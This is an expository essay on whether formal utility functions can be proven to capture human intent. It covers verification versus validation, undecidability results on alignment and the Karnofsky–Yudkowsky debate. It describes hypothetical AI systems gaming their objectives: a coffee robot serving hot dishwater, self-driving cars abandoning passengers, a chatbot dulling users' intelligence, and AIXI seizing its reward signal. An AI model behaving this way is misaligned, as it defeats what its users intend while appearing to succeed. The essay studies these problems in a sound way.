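# Formal Utility Functions and Human Intent: Whether Non-Formal Reasoning Can Be Avoided

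## Formal utility functions and what people intend by them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that a system can choose the action with the highest expected value. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe rational choice. In artificial intelligence, a designer can also write one down to state a goal, and the system then searches for actions that score well on it. Because the function is mathematical, people can prove theorems about any system that maximizes it.

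A utility function can be formally specified and still not rank outcomes as people want. Human intent means what the people concerned want the system to bring about, including what they would say on reflection about cases they did not foresee. This intent is not stated in mathematics, so somebody has to judge whether the formula matches it. The question is whether a proof could ever replace that judgment and, if not, how much that matters.

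### Expected utility

An action rarely leads to one outcome for certain. The expected utility of an action A is therefore a weighted average. Take each outcome o, multiply its utility U(o) by the probability P_A(o) that A leads to it, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

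If we replace the numbers 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the advice reverses because taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. With the original numbers, the umbrella was the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeded one half, but the new spacing between the numbers raises that threshold to two thirds. A designer could therefore rank every sure outcome correctly and still build a system that gives the wrong advice. The only changes certain to preserve every choice are multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, adding the same constant to all of them, or both.

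John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 where suitable numbers could come from. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences are not circular, that any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which of them the person prefers. The proof constructs the function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.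 For carrying an umbrella in the dry, this utility is one half for the walker with the original numbers and one third for the walker with the new ones.

The recipe builds a utility function from the person's own comparisons. So the theorem guarantees that a person whose comparisons are orderly enough has a utility function, but it does not settle whether the function a designer has written down is that person's.

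People's preferences may also not be orderly enough for a utility function to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" but describes four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Groups add another difficulty, because if utility measures one person's preferences, Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 have no common unit. "What the people concerned want" may then not correspond to any single function until somebody decides how to weigh Alice against Bob. These problems are serious for ambitious goals, but the gap between formula and intent appears even when one person has a simple wish that raises none of them.

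### Formal and non-formal reasoning

The arithmetic in the umbrella case is formal reasoning because anyone could check every step by applying fixed rules to the symbols, without knowing what the symbols stand for. Choosing the 5 took non-formal reasoning, which depends on what its terms mean or on judging particular cases, and which no fixed rules certify.

Non-formal reasoning may still be careful and reliable. A pathologist who tells a tumour from a harmless cyst reasons non-formally, and may be right nearly every time. A flawless formal derivation can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. "Formal" describes how people can check an argument, but the argument's trustworthiness also depends on its premises.

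Most practical arguments mix formal and non-formal reasoning, and people can choose how to divide the work between them. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, part of a textbook on software testing, discuss the rule that every significant technical term in a requirements document must have a definition in its glossary. A program can hardly check this, because deciding which terms are significant takes human judgment, and people who check it by hand find it tedious and make mistakes. So they split the rule. Writers mark each significant term in a special typographic style, and a program then makes a completely precise check that every marked term appears in the glossary. People still have to decide what to mark and whether the definitions are clear and correct, but less is left to their judgment, and a reviewer can see exactly where they have to use it.

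### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. Validation checks that the specification is the one people wanted. The software engineer Barry Boehm is credited with the usual mnemonic, which UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, words as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

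Usage is looser than the mnemonic suggests. In Boehm's own 1984 definition, which the same slides reproduce, validation checks compliance with the software requirements. If those requirements are written down, validation also compares a product with a text. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College, which warn that the terminology is not standardized, instead define validation by the user's "needs and intent". Pezzè and Young draw the sharpest distinction, and their sense of validation is the one that matters for utility functions. For them, verification always checks consistency between two descriptions, whereas validation compares a description with actual needs and so "necessarily involves human judgment".

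The difference between a formal specification and what people intend by it limits what a proof of correctness can establish. Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988) reports the testing researcher William Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. Nobody can claim that the product is correct without showing that the formal specification reflects exactly what the user expects.

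A sample table in the UC Irvine slides requires a train's control software to open the doors when the train is stopped, and the test is that the doors open once ground speed equals zero. A train held at a red signal on a bridge also has a ground speed of zero, so software that opened the doors there would pass. Another row requires closed doors "during all operational activities", but its test applies only from 1 mph upwards, so it doesn't cover the stopped train. The table is a teaching example, and no railway would rely on it alone. But a reader finds the fault by thinking about trains and passengers, since checking the software against the two tests would not reveal it.

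### The adequacy claim

A utility function is a specification that grades every outcome instead of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. As with other specifications, it involves two separate claims. The first is that a system maximizes the function. This is a claim about the system and the function, and people can in principle prove it. The second, the adequacy claim, is that the function ranks outcomes as the people concerned intend, so it relates a formula to what people want. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

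Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch coffee. The robot's designer gives it a function that scores 1 when at least 200 ml of liquid above 60 °C is within 30 cm of the person, and 0 otherwise. This is a reasonable attempt, because it captures that the cup should be full, hot and within reach.

A mug of hot dishwater at the person's elbow scores 1 because it satisfies the formula, even though it defeats the intent. A mug of fresh coffee on the desk 40 cm away scores 0, although the person can reach it easily and would be content with it.

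A robot that maximizes expected utility will act on this mismatch. Suppose the coffee machine jams one time in ten and the kettle fails one time in a hundred. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, an action's expected utility is its probability of scoring 1. Making coffee therefore has an expected utility of 0.90 and boiling plain water has 0.99, so the robot brings hot water. A proof that the robot maximizes its function would be sound, but it would also imply that the robot prefers boiling water to making coffee.

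The function also gives the same score to many outcomes that people would rank very differently. Coffee on the desk scores 1 whether or not the person's laptop is in pieces on the floor. If running through the hall raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91, running has the higher expected utility, whatever the robot knocks over on the way.

The designer can repair the formula. Add a condition on caffeine, and plain water no longer passes, but strong tea does. Require brewed coffee, and yesterday's dregs pass once the robot has reheated them. Each repair is a formal change, but each begins when somebody pictures an outcome and recognizes it as wrong, and the recognition comes from knowing what people want coffee for. (The formula also takes it for granted that the robot's model of the world contains such things as persons and liquids, which is a difficulty of its own.)

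These judgments are not doubtful. We can be about as certain that dishwater is not coffee as we are of the arithmetic that led the robot to the kettle. But it is hard to think of all the cases, and how hard depends on what the system can do. If the robot can only press the button on a coffee machine and carry the cup, the original formula may work well, because the dishwater case never arises. If the robot can use a kettle and a sink and move freely around the house, the same formula fails. In practice, the adequacy claim is about the outcomes a system could bring about, so it becomes stronger and harder to support as the system becomes more capable. It has to cover risks as well as sure outcomes, as the umbrella example showed.

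### Where the question arose

In AI, the question took shape in early work on "Friendly AI", meaning highly capable AI whose goals would be and remain good for people. Much of that work took place at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers worried particularly about systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own code, and hoped to prove that such a system would keep its goals through every rewrite.

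In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the institute. He complained, among other things, that it neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to maximize a utility function, and a tool such as Google Maps, which works out options and displays them for a person to use or ignore. He sketched a general-purpose tool in a few lines of pseudocode. The program would construct a utility function from the user's request, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action with the highest utility without carrying it out.

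Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the sketch left its hardest parts unexplained, including the line that turned a request into a utility function, which Karnofsky had described as a human-quality ability to understand what the speaker wants. He argued that showing plans to a person did not avoid the problem, because the program still needs a formal criterion for choosing what to show. A criterion based on how accurate the user's beliefs become can favor a bleak forecast that comes true because it leads the user to give up. One based on how good the result is can favor a false explanation that steers the user towards that result. Yudkowsky concluded that there is a gap between English that sounds benevolent and algorithms that are benevolent, and that "just make suggestions" is still an English description rather than an algorithm.

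Yudkowsky still thought mathematics was useful here. He gave the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that maximizes reward. Because Hutter had written exact equations, readers could work out that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and Hutter came to agree. With a vaguer proposal, the author could have replied that he meant something else. The equations made the mistake possible to find, but finding it still took people who could connect them to events in the world. Yudkowsky gave proofs about self-modification a similarly modest role. He expected disaster without them and thought the system might work with them, but he thought safety depended mostly on choosing the right thing to prove. The institute said again in 2013 that proofs do not guarantee friendliness.

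Karnofsky and Yudkowsky thus agreed that a proof would not be enough, but they disagreed about how much hope was left once people had done everything they could. Karnofsky put the chance of a very bad outcome above 90 percent, even for a design with a proof that leading experts had checked. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that in advance, since the hidden complexity of human wishes and the number of subtle pitfalls are both finite.

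### What "unavoidable" could mean

The claim that non-formal reasoning is unavoidable can therefore mean different things. It may mean that however much of the argument people formalize, at least one link between the formula and the intent will still rest on judgment. One such link is enough to make the claim true, even if that judgment might be as secure as the judgment that dishwater is not coffee.

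It may mean instead that most of the argument must be non-formal, which could well be true of some goals and false of others. In the glossary case, people do the marking and read over the definitions, and a program does the rest. In the coffee robot case, nearly all the work is thinking of outcomes and judging them, and the formal part is a line of arithmetic.

Or it may mean that high confidence is out of reach, which is close to what Karnofsky believed. But careful judgment can be very reliable, so even a great many non-formal steps do not by themselves rule out high confidence. Anyone who holds this view needs separate evidence that people misjudge the goals they would give to capable systems, and that further checking would not catch the errors in time.

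## The argument that no proof can show a formula means what was intended

The weakest of the three readings is that at least one link between the formula and the intent must rest on judgment. There is a short argument for it:

1. A proof shows that one formula follows from others by fixed rules.
2. What people intend does not come as a formula.
3. The adequacy claim relates a formula to what people intend.
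4. Therefore no proof can establish the adequacy claim on its own.
5. Somebody could first write the intent down as a second formula and prove that the two formulas agree. But the claim that the second formula captures the intent is a new adequacy claim, so steps 1 to 4 apply to it as well.

To see why step 4 follows, suppose a designer claims to have proved that the coffee robot's function ranks outcomes as Alice does. The proof must contain some symbol, say W, for Alice's ranking. Formal rules don't depend on what a symbol stands for, so every step remains valid if W stands for Bob's ranking instead. But Bob dislikes coffee and drinks hot water, so the function cannot match both rankings. The proof must therefore have started from a premise that is true of Alice and false of Bob, such as "W places fresh coffee above hot water", and that premise came from somebody who knows what Alice likes.

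*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020), a paper that tries to define alignment mathematically, shows how the regress in Step 5 arises. It describes a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars that learns from a reward with penalties for accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement. One day all the cars stop. The puzzled passengers get out, the doors lock, and the cars drive off empty at exactly the legal speed. They score almost perfectly because the reward doesn't include carrying people.

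To define what went wrong, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce an "alignment verifier", a function that takes any sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if it is aligned with human interests and 0 if not. This function lets them define an aligned policy and prove theorems about it, for example that one can check in reasonable computing time whether a policy learned in a simulator is aligned. But the definition gives no way to compute the verifier. They acknowledge this and state as an assumption that a human validator exists.

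If a formula replaced the human validator, we would have to ask whether it returns 1 for exactly the sequences that people would accept, which is the same question we had about the reward. If the human stays, that person may judge wrongly. In another of their examples, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy learns that people with lower IQs tend to be happier, and slowly makes its users less intelligent. A person looking at the record might not notice, especially if the variables describing each state don't include intelligence.

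The regress stops when somebody looks at a formula and judges, rightly or wrongly, that it captures what they want. An extra round can be useful, though. If two people write the coffee function independently, a program can search for outcomes that the two versions score differently, and somebody can then think about each one. If the versions agree everywhere, that is some evidence that both are right, although both people may have overlooked the same problem, such as the dishwater.

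### The debate about proving programs correct

Computer scientists argued about this step long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) disputed that programmers could make software trustworthy by proving it correct. Their main argument was sociological. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalize it and use it, and this is also how they find mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so no community will ever correct them. They predicted that an automatic verifier, given a real program, would never return "VERIFIED".

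That prediction soon proved wrong. By 1985, researchers had published correctness proofs for small operating systems and compilers. A machine can also check a proof that no person would want to read, which removes much of the need for a community of readers.

A second argument, made in a single paragraph of the paper, has held up much better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so there must be a transition from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal." De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that it was controversial. They said they would not object to verification on this ground, but wondered how people who wanted everything formal could account for the transition.

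They also pointed out that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people arrived at the two independently. In practice, programmers change the program when it fails to meet the specification, and change the specification when they discover a problem with it through the program. The same could happen with a utility function. If a designer keeps adjusting it until the system seems to behave well in a set of trials, good behaviour in those trials is weak evidence that the function is adequate, because the designer has fitted it to them.

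The journal printed letters in reply under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One of them argues that a proof can rule out errors of implementation but not errors of specification. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting later on his own *Letter to the Editor*, wrote that the paper contained excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. He thought it offered a false choice between ignoring verification completely and believing the claims of verification's most naive supporters.

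*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates the argument with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tensions were fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. The station's radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. Nobody had proved the software correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because it would have shown that the program handled radar signals as its designers had specified, and they had not thought of the moon.

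He explains that a program works from a model of the world, and that a model has to leave things out. Some traffic lights, for instance, detect waiting vehicles by their metal, so they miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or description corresponds to its model. Smith argues that there is no such theory of how the model corresponds to the world, and that proofs of correctness do not address that second correspondence.

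At Thule, everyone agreed that they wanted an alarm for missiles and none for the moon, but the model didn't match the world. Smith also describes a case in which the intent itself is unclear. The people want peace. The president takes this to require a strong defence, the defence department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and so on through weapons designers, computer companies and engineers, until a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. If "correct" means doing what somebody intended, a program could be correct by the technician's intent and still be a disaster for everybody else. Somebody therefore has to decide whose intent counts before anyone can ask whether a formula matches it.

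The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Ladkin (1996) is less sweeping. In *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, he points to compiled records of computer failures, some due to carelessness and others so subtle that only experience revealed them. Even if Leveson is right about accidents, accident records omit the failures that testing and proof prevented, so her claim does not show that checking the implementation is unimportant.

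The philosopher James Fetzer revived the argument in 1988 with his article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a physical machine. People can prove things about an algorithm, but they can learn how a machine will behave only from experience, so he concluded that no proof could guarantee a program's performance. Verification researchers replied angrily that he had attacked a straw man, saying that he cited nobody who had promised an absolute guarantee and that their own technical papers were careful about the limits of proof.

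Taken literally, Fetzer's conclusion is also too strong. We can prove that any lamp is either lit or not lit at each moment. This proof guarantees something about a physical object, but the result is true of every possible lamp, working or broken, so we can't use it to determine which lamp we have or which one we would want. To prove anything more informative, we need premises about the particular lamp. In any case, Fetzer was concerned with the gap between a program and a machine, and closing that gap completely would not affect the adequacy claim.

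### Intent as a fact about the brain

People's intentions presumably depend on the state of their brains, which are physical objects that science could in principle describe exactly. If so, the second premise looks doubtful, because intent would be a formal object.

Suppose we had a complete description B of Alice's brain. We would still need a function that takes a brain description and returns a ranking of outcomes. Say that Alice is trying to give up smoking. One function returns what she would choose if someone offered her a cigarette now, and another returns what she would endorse after thinking it over for a week. A sufficiently powerful computer could work out both exactly from B. They give opposite answers about the cigarette, and B contains no label marking one of them as what she really wants. Whoever picks the second function has made a judgment about what it is to want something.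 (Some proposals define an AI system's goal by pointing at people's considered judgments, and they have to make this choice too.)

A materialist might reply that one of these functions is correct, just as H₂O is the correct formula for water. That may well be true, and evidence might one day make us as sure of it as we are of water's composition. But chemists learned that composition by experiment, not by deduction from axioms, and they had to recognize the liquid in their flasks as water before they could learn anything about water from it. The comparison gives good reason to think that support for an adequacy claim could become extremely strong, but the support would consist of scientific evidence and judgment, and the claim would still not be a theorem.

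A few intentions are already close to formal. Someone who wants a program to win at chess can point to the rules, which programmers have encoded many times with little disagreement. People must still judge whether the encoded game is chess, and whether the person wants wins only by good play or would also accept a program that wins by crashing its opponent's computer.

A person could also define "good" as whatever the utility function scores highly, which would make the adequacy claim true by definition. But if she complained when the robot brought dishwater, that would show her definition had not described what she wanted.

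### Whether the point is special to AI

Another objection accepts the premises but holds that they reveal nothing in particular about AI, because every chain of reasons, even in physics and logic, ends in assumptions that have no formal justification. De Millo and colleagues themselves begin with a remark in which the logician J. Barkley Rosser raises the adequacy question about logic itself. Rosser asks someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness how they will show that it is the same as his own vague, intuitive idea of correctness, and adds that "intuition is the final authority."

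The objection is correct that the argument applies to all reasoning, but that includes reasoning about utility functions, so the conclusion stands. The objection is still a useful reminder that a non-formal step is not a defect in itself, because if it were, we would have to distrust arithmetic.

The cases still differ in how much the judgment has to cover and how well people can check it. Rosser's question is about a few definitions that logicians have used and criticized for generations, and mathematicians can sometimes rely less on intuition by using techniques such as squeezing arguments. A utility function for a capable system assigns a score to every outcome the system could bring about. Nobody has imagined most of these outcomes, and the system will search among them for high scores.

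The argument therefore establishes only the first reading. Its steps contain no assumption about how long the non-formal part of the reasoning is or how often people get such judgments wrong, so they cannot show that most of the reasoning must be non-formal or that high confidence is unattainable.

### What undecidability rules out

Several recent papers claim to prove much more, using theorems from computer science. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that somebody has already expressed people's values as a "judge function", which takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. The paper then shows that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system's outputs always satisfy the judge function.

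The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take an arbitrary program P and an arbitrary input x and always answer correctly whether P, when it runs on x, eventually stops. To show that some other task is impossible, it is enough to show that a program that could do it would also solve the halting problem. In a simplified form, the steps for alignment are these:

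1. Suppose there were a checker that could read the code of any AI system and always answer correctly whether the system ever produces an output that the judge forbids.
2. Take any program P and input x. We want to know whether P stops on x.
3. Write a new system Q. Whatever input Q receives, it begins by running P on x internally, without displaying anything. If that run ever finishes, Q produces a forbidden output.
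4. If P stops on x, then Q produces a forbidden output. If P runs forever, Q never gets past its first stage and produces nothing.
5. So Q misbehaves exactly when P stops on x.
6. Give Q's code to the checker. Its answer about Q tells us whether P stops on x.
7. The same procedure works for every P and x, so it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

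Rice's theorem generalizes this result. It covers every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers do not have. A neural network that always finishes its computation and takes L-bit inputs has only 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues accept this but note that the checking would be far too slow to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses finite memory with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, according to which no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware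 configurations. This does not rule out exhaustively checking a single finite machine, which remains possible in principle.

These theorems rule out a checker that works for every system, but some particular systems can still be proven to satisfy the judge. For example, if a system answers "do nothing" to every input and the judge always permits doing nothing, the proof takes one line. Melo and colleagues give a more useful example. They take any model that is certain to halt, pass each of its outputs to the judge, and replace any output the judge rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system provably satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody understands how the model works. The guarantee covers single outputs, so it can fail if the model runs repeatedly as an agent and the judge never checks the whole sequence. Such a loop may also never end, so they propose limiting the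 number of steps. They conclude that developers should build systems out of parts with known guarantees instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems.

Some programs cannot be proved to behave well, even if they never misbehave. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and misbehave if it found one. If those axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove that the program will never misbehave. But a designer can avoid building a program like that.

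The filter is only as reliable as its judge. If the judge were the coffee robot's scoring function, the filter would accept the dishwater. Melo and colleagues recognize this and call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. The undecidability theorems are about whether a system satisfies a formula, so even a perfect checker would not settle the adequacy claim.

### Intractability and rarity

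A problem can be decidable and still take too long to solve. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, one counterexample is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety in every case. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. It constructs a policy that reads in values for the variables and gives a safe output if the formula is true for those values and a harmful one if it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^n combinations of values. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

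This is a worst-case result, and some problems that are very hard in the worst case are easy in practice. Yao replies that the worst case is the relevant one for advanced AI, because a capable system will search for the edge cases that its designers missed. That is a good reason to require a policy to be safe on every input. But the hardness result is about the worst policy a verifier might have to check, and designers who care about verification can choose a policy that is easy to check. Yao's reply is stronger for trained networks, because developers do not choose their weights directly and training does not usually favour networks that are easy to verify. How hard these networks are to check in practice is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

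Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. This seems wrong as a general claim. One counterexample is a network that opens a valve when its output is above 0, in a plant where keeping the valve shut is always safe. If the output is below −5 for every permitted input, any small enough change to the weights will keep it below 0. All the nearby networks are therefore safe too, and together they fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372 percent) fell below the hazard threshold of 0.01. Safe policies were rare by that standard, but if they had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

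The paper comes closest to the question of intent in an informal argument that Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules a system should follow. To make the system safe, they must give it examples that mark the boundaries of each rule. But they could produce those examples only if they already knew the rules completely.

The last step is doubtful. People can often classify an example without being able to state a rule that covers it, as they do when they reject the dishwater. The argument does show that somebody has to classify the examples by non-formal judgment. Even then, the examples may not cover the cases that matter.

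Yao's formal results do not address this judgment. They assume a function H that gives each output a degree of harm, with 0 meaning safe. H has the same role as the alignment verifier, and the theorems hold whether or not H matches what anybody would call harm.

### Theorems about intent itself

Szasz (2026) addresses intent more directly. According to Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026), Szasz considers predicates that are true when a system has achieved what people intended in an open-ended task. He proves that these predicates are undecidable and at least as hard as the halting problem. He also proves that no finite syntactic description of prohibited behaviour can equal the intent predicate for a task that cannot be finitely described.

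People can state an undecidable property exactly, as in "this program halts." So the first result does not show that intent cannot be stated formally. The second applies only to tasks that have no finite description, and whether human intentions include such tasks is a question about people that we cannot answer with a theorem about predicates.

More generally, anyone who wants to prove mathematically that intent is beyond formal certification must first define intent formally, or at least assume that it has certain formal properties. To apply the theorem to Alice, somebody must then judge that her intent fits the definition or has those properties. That judgment is another non-formal step, so even applying a proof that formal methods fail relies on one.

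The judgment may be modest. To apply Rice's theorem to Alice, we need to assume that she would accept the behaviour of some programs and reject that of others, which is almost certainly true. We also need to assume that her verdict depends only on which output the program gives for each input. This is less certain, because she may care how the system reached its decision, or about consequences that depend on the state of the world as well as on the output.

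### Fixed specifications and changing values

Spizzirri argues philosophically, without claiming a proof, that any fixed formal statement of values faces three difficulties. First, records of what people choose do not determine what ought to happen, which is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Second, human values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, in which case no single utility function can represent them. Third, a capable system changes the world in ways that change what the terms in its specification mean. For example, developers might train an assistant to obtain users' consent, defined as their explicit approval. If the assistant later becomes good at building emotional rapport, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their explicit approval may then no longer be the kind of consent the developers cared about.

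Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For example, a system can keep several objectives instead of one, but it still has to choose a single action, and behavioural data cannot determine how it should weigh the objectives.

These difficulties are not equally relevant to the adequacy claim. What Alice wants is a fact about Alice, even if it is hard to establish, so the gap between "is" and "ought" matters mainly when the goal is to do what is right and not just what she wants. Incommensurable values matter for running a society but hardly at all for fetching coffee. The consent example is more widely relevant because it shows that a formula can be adequate when people adopt it and later become inadequate without anyone changing it.

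Spizzirri also discusses a regress. We might try to resolve conflicts between values by specifying how people want those conflicts resolved. But these higher-order preferences may conflict too, so the process must either continue forever or end in an arbitrary choice. This argument overlooks that the process could end in a well-supported, non-formal judgment. If Alice and Bob disagree about how to share the last cup of coffee but agree to toss a coin, nobody has to formalize their reasons for thinking a coin toss is fair.

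Spizzirri's remedy is a specification that never becomes final, so that the system can keep revising its goals and the concepts it uses to understand them. Fixed specifications may be adequate for narrow tools that people monitor. Spizzirri predicts that they will fail for autonomous systems, but calls this "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty." Open revision would help with cases like consent. But somebody has to be able to tell good revisions from bad ones, so running the system would always require non-formal judgment.

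### When people decide what they intended

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target and that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one. Großmann also argues that alignment would not prevent all serious harm from AI, because individually aligned systems can still cause harm through their interactions. To support the claim about guarantees, Großmann cites Yao's result and other hardness theorems, but concedes that they describe worst cases and that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means that there is no general guarantee across open-ended uses, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests.

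Intent may not be definite enough for a formula to match. "What the user intended" could refer to an explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequences the user expected, or whatever outcome the user would have endorsed. Großmann argues that unless people settle which of these they mean before the system acts, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards, and the charge of misalignment becomes impossible to test. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later contributed to serious harm. It would be unfair to conclude that the system had been misaligned in 2000. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what somebody could have known at the time.

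But fixing every verdict in advance would be too strict. Alice never told anyone that dishwater was unacceptable, but her complaint when it arrives is still good evidence of what she wanted all along. To separate this kind of evidence from hindsight, we can ask what she would have said if someone had described the outcome beforehand. She would have rejected the dishwater, so the robot's function was wrong from the start. If people in 2000 had heard a full description of the later harm, they would have rejected that too. In their case, though, the mistake could lie entirely in the forecast. A system whose utility function ranked the harm exactly as people would could still have invented the transformer if it underestimated the harm's probability.

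## How well formal definitions capture intended meaning in mathematics and software

If every adequacy claim rests on at least one judgment, it matters how reliable those judgments can be. They should be easiest to make in mathematics and software, where people write about numbers, lists and rules rather than physical settings such as a kitchen, and their ideas are already fairly precise. In a few famous cases from logic, the judgment has become about as secure as anything people believe, but in everyday practice even experts often write down the wrong formula.

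### Replacing a vague notion with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague notion with an exact one. One of his examples was replacing "warmer", which people judge by feel, with temperature, which they measure with a thermometer.

Carnap set four requirements. The new notion must be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. For example, things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. It must be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It must also be fruitful, letting people state many general laws, as temperature does in the physics of gases. Finally, it should be simple, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only for choosing among candidates that meet the other three requirements.

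Similarity is much weaker than sameness. A metal railing in January feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and physicists do not hold this against thermometers. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method, and people usually summarize his objection as the complaint that explication changes the subject. Someone asks about the old notion and gets an answer about a new one. (*On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) defends Strawson against this summary as unfair to him.)

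Whether replacing an informal notion with a formal one does harm depends on what people want the formal one for. A physicist can work with temperature and forget about "warmer". But a heating system that holds the air at 21 °C does little for someone who wants to feel warm and is sitting in a draught. Utility functions have the same problem as the heating system, because the system acts on the formal definition while people still want what it was meant to capture. A formula that is right in most cases may therefore not be enough.

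### Kreisel's squeezing argument

People can sometimes show that a formal notion covers the same cases as an informal one. The logician Georg Kreisel gave the best-known example in a 1967 paper, which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies as the standard source. The philosopher Peter Smith's *Squeezing arguments* (2010) sets out the steps of the argument.

Informally, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if true premises never lead to a false conclusion, whatever things the world contains and whatever the argument's names and predicates mean. "Every cat is hungry, Tom is a cat, so Tom is hungry" is valid in this sense. "Some cats are hungry, Tom is a cat, so Tom is hungry" is not, because if "cat" means even number, "hungry" means greater than 10, and "Tom" means 2, both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

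The words "whatever things the world contains" are vague. Logicians disagree about how large a collection of things can be, and the standard exact definition of validity considers only collections that count as sets. An argument might conceivably pass that test and still fail in some larger collection. Kreisel's argument rules this out for first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some":

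1. If a standard proof system lets us derive the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid. We accept this because we can look at each rule of the system and see that it never leads from truth to falsehood.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers, like the one about Tom. We accept this because a valid argument must work for all subject matters, and numbers are one of them.
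3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, the proof system contains a derivation of it. This is a theorem of mathematical logic.
4. Write D for the derivable arguments, V for the valid ones and N for those without a numerical counterexample. Then D ⊆ V ⊆ N ⊆ D, so all three are the same.

Only step 3 is purely formal. Steps 1 and 2 are about validity itself, and people accept them because they understand what validity means. The mathematician Timothy Chow makes this point about squeezing arguments in general in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a mailing list post. To reach a conclusion about the informal concept, we have to affirm some relationship between it and the precise ones, and he says this part "is not mathematical."

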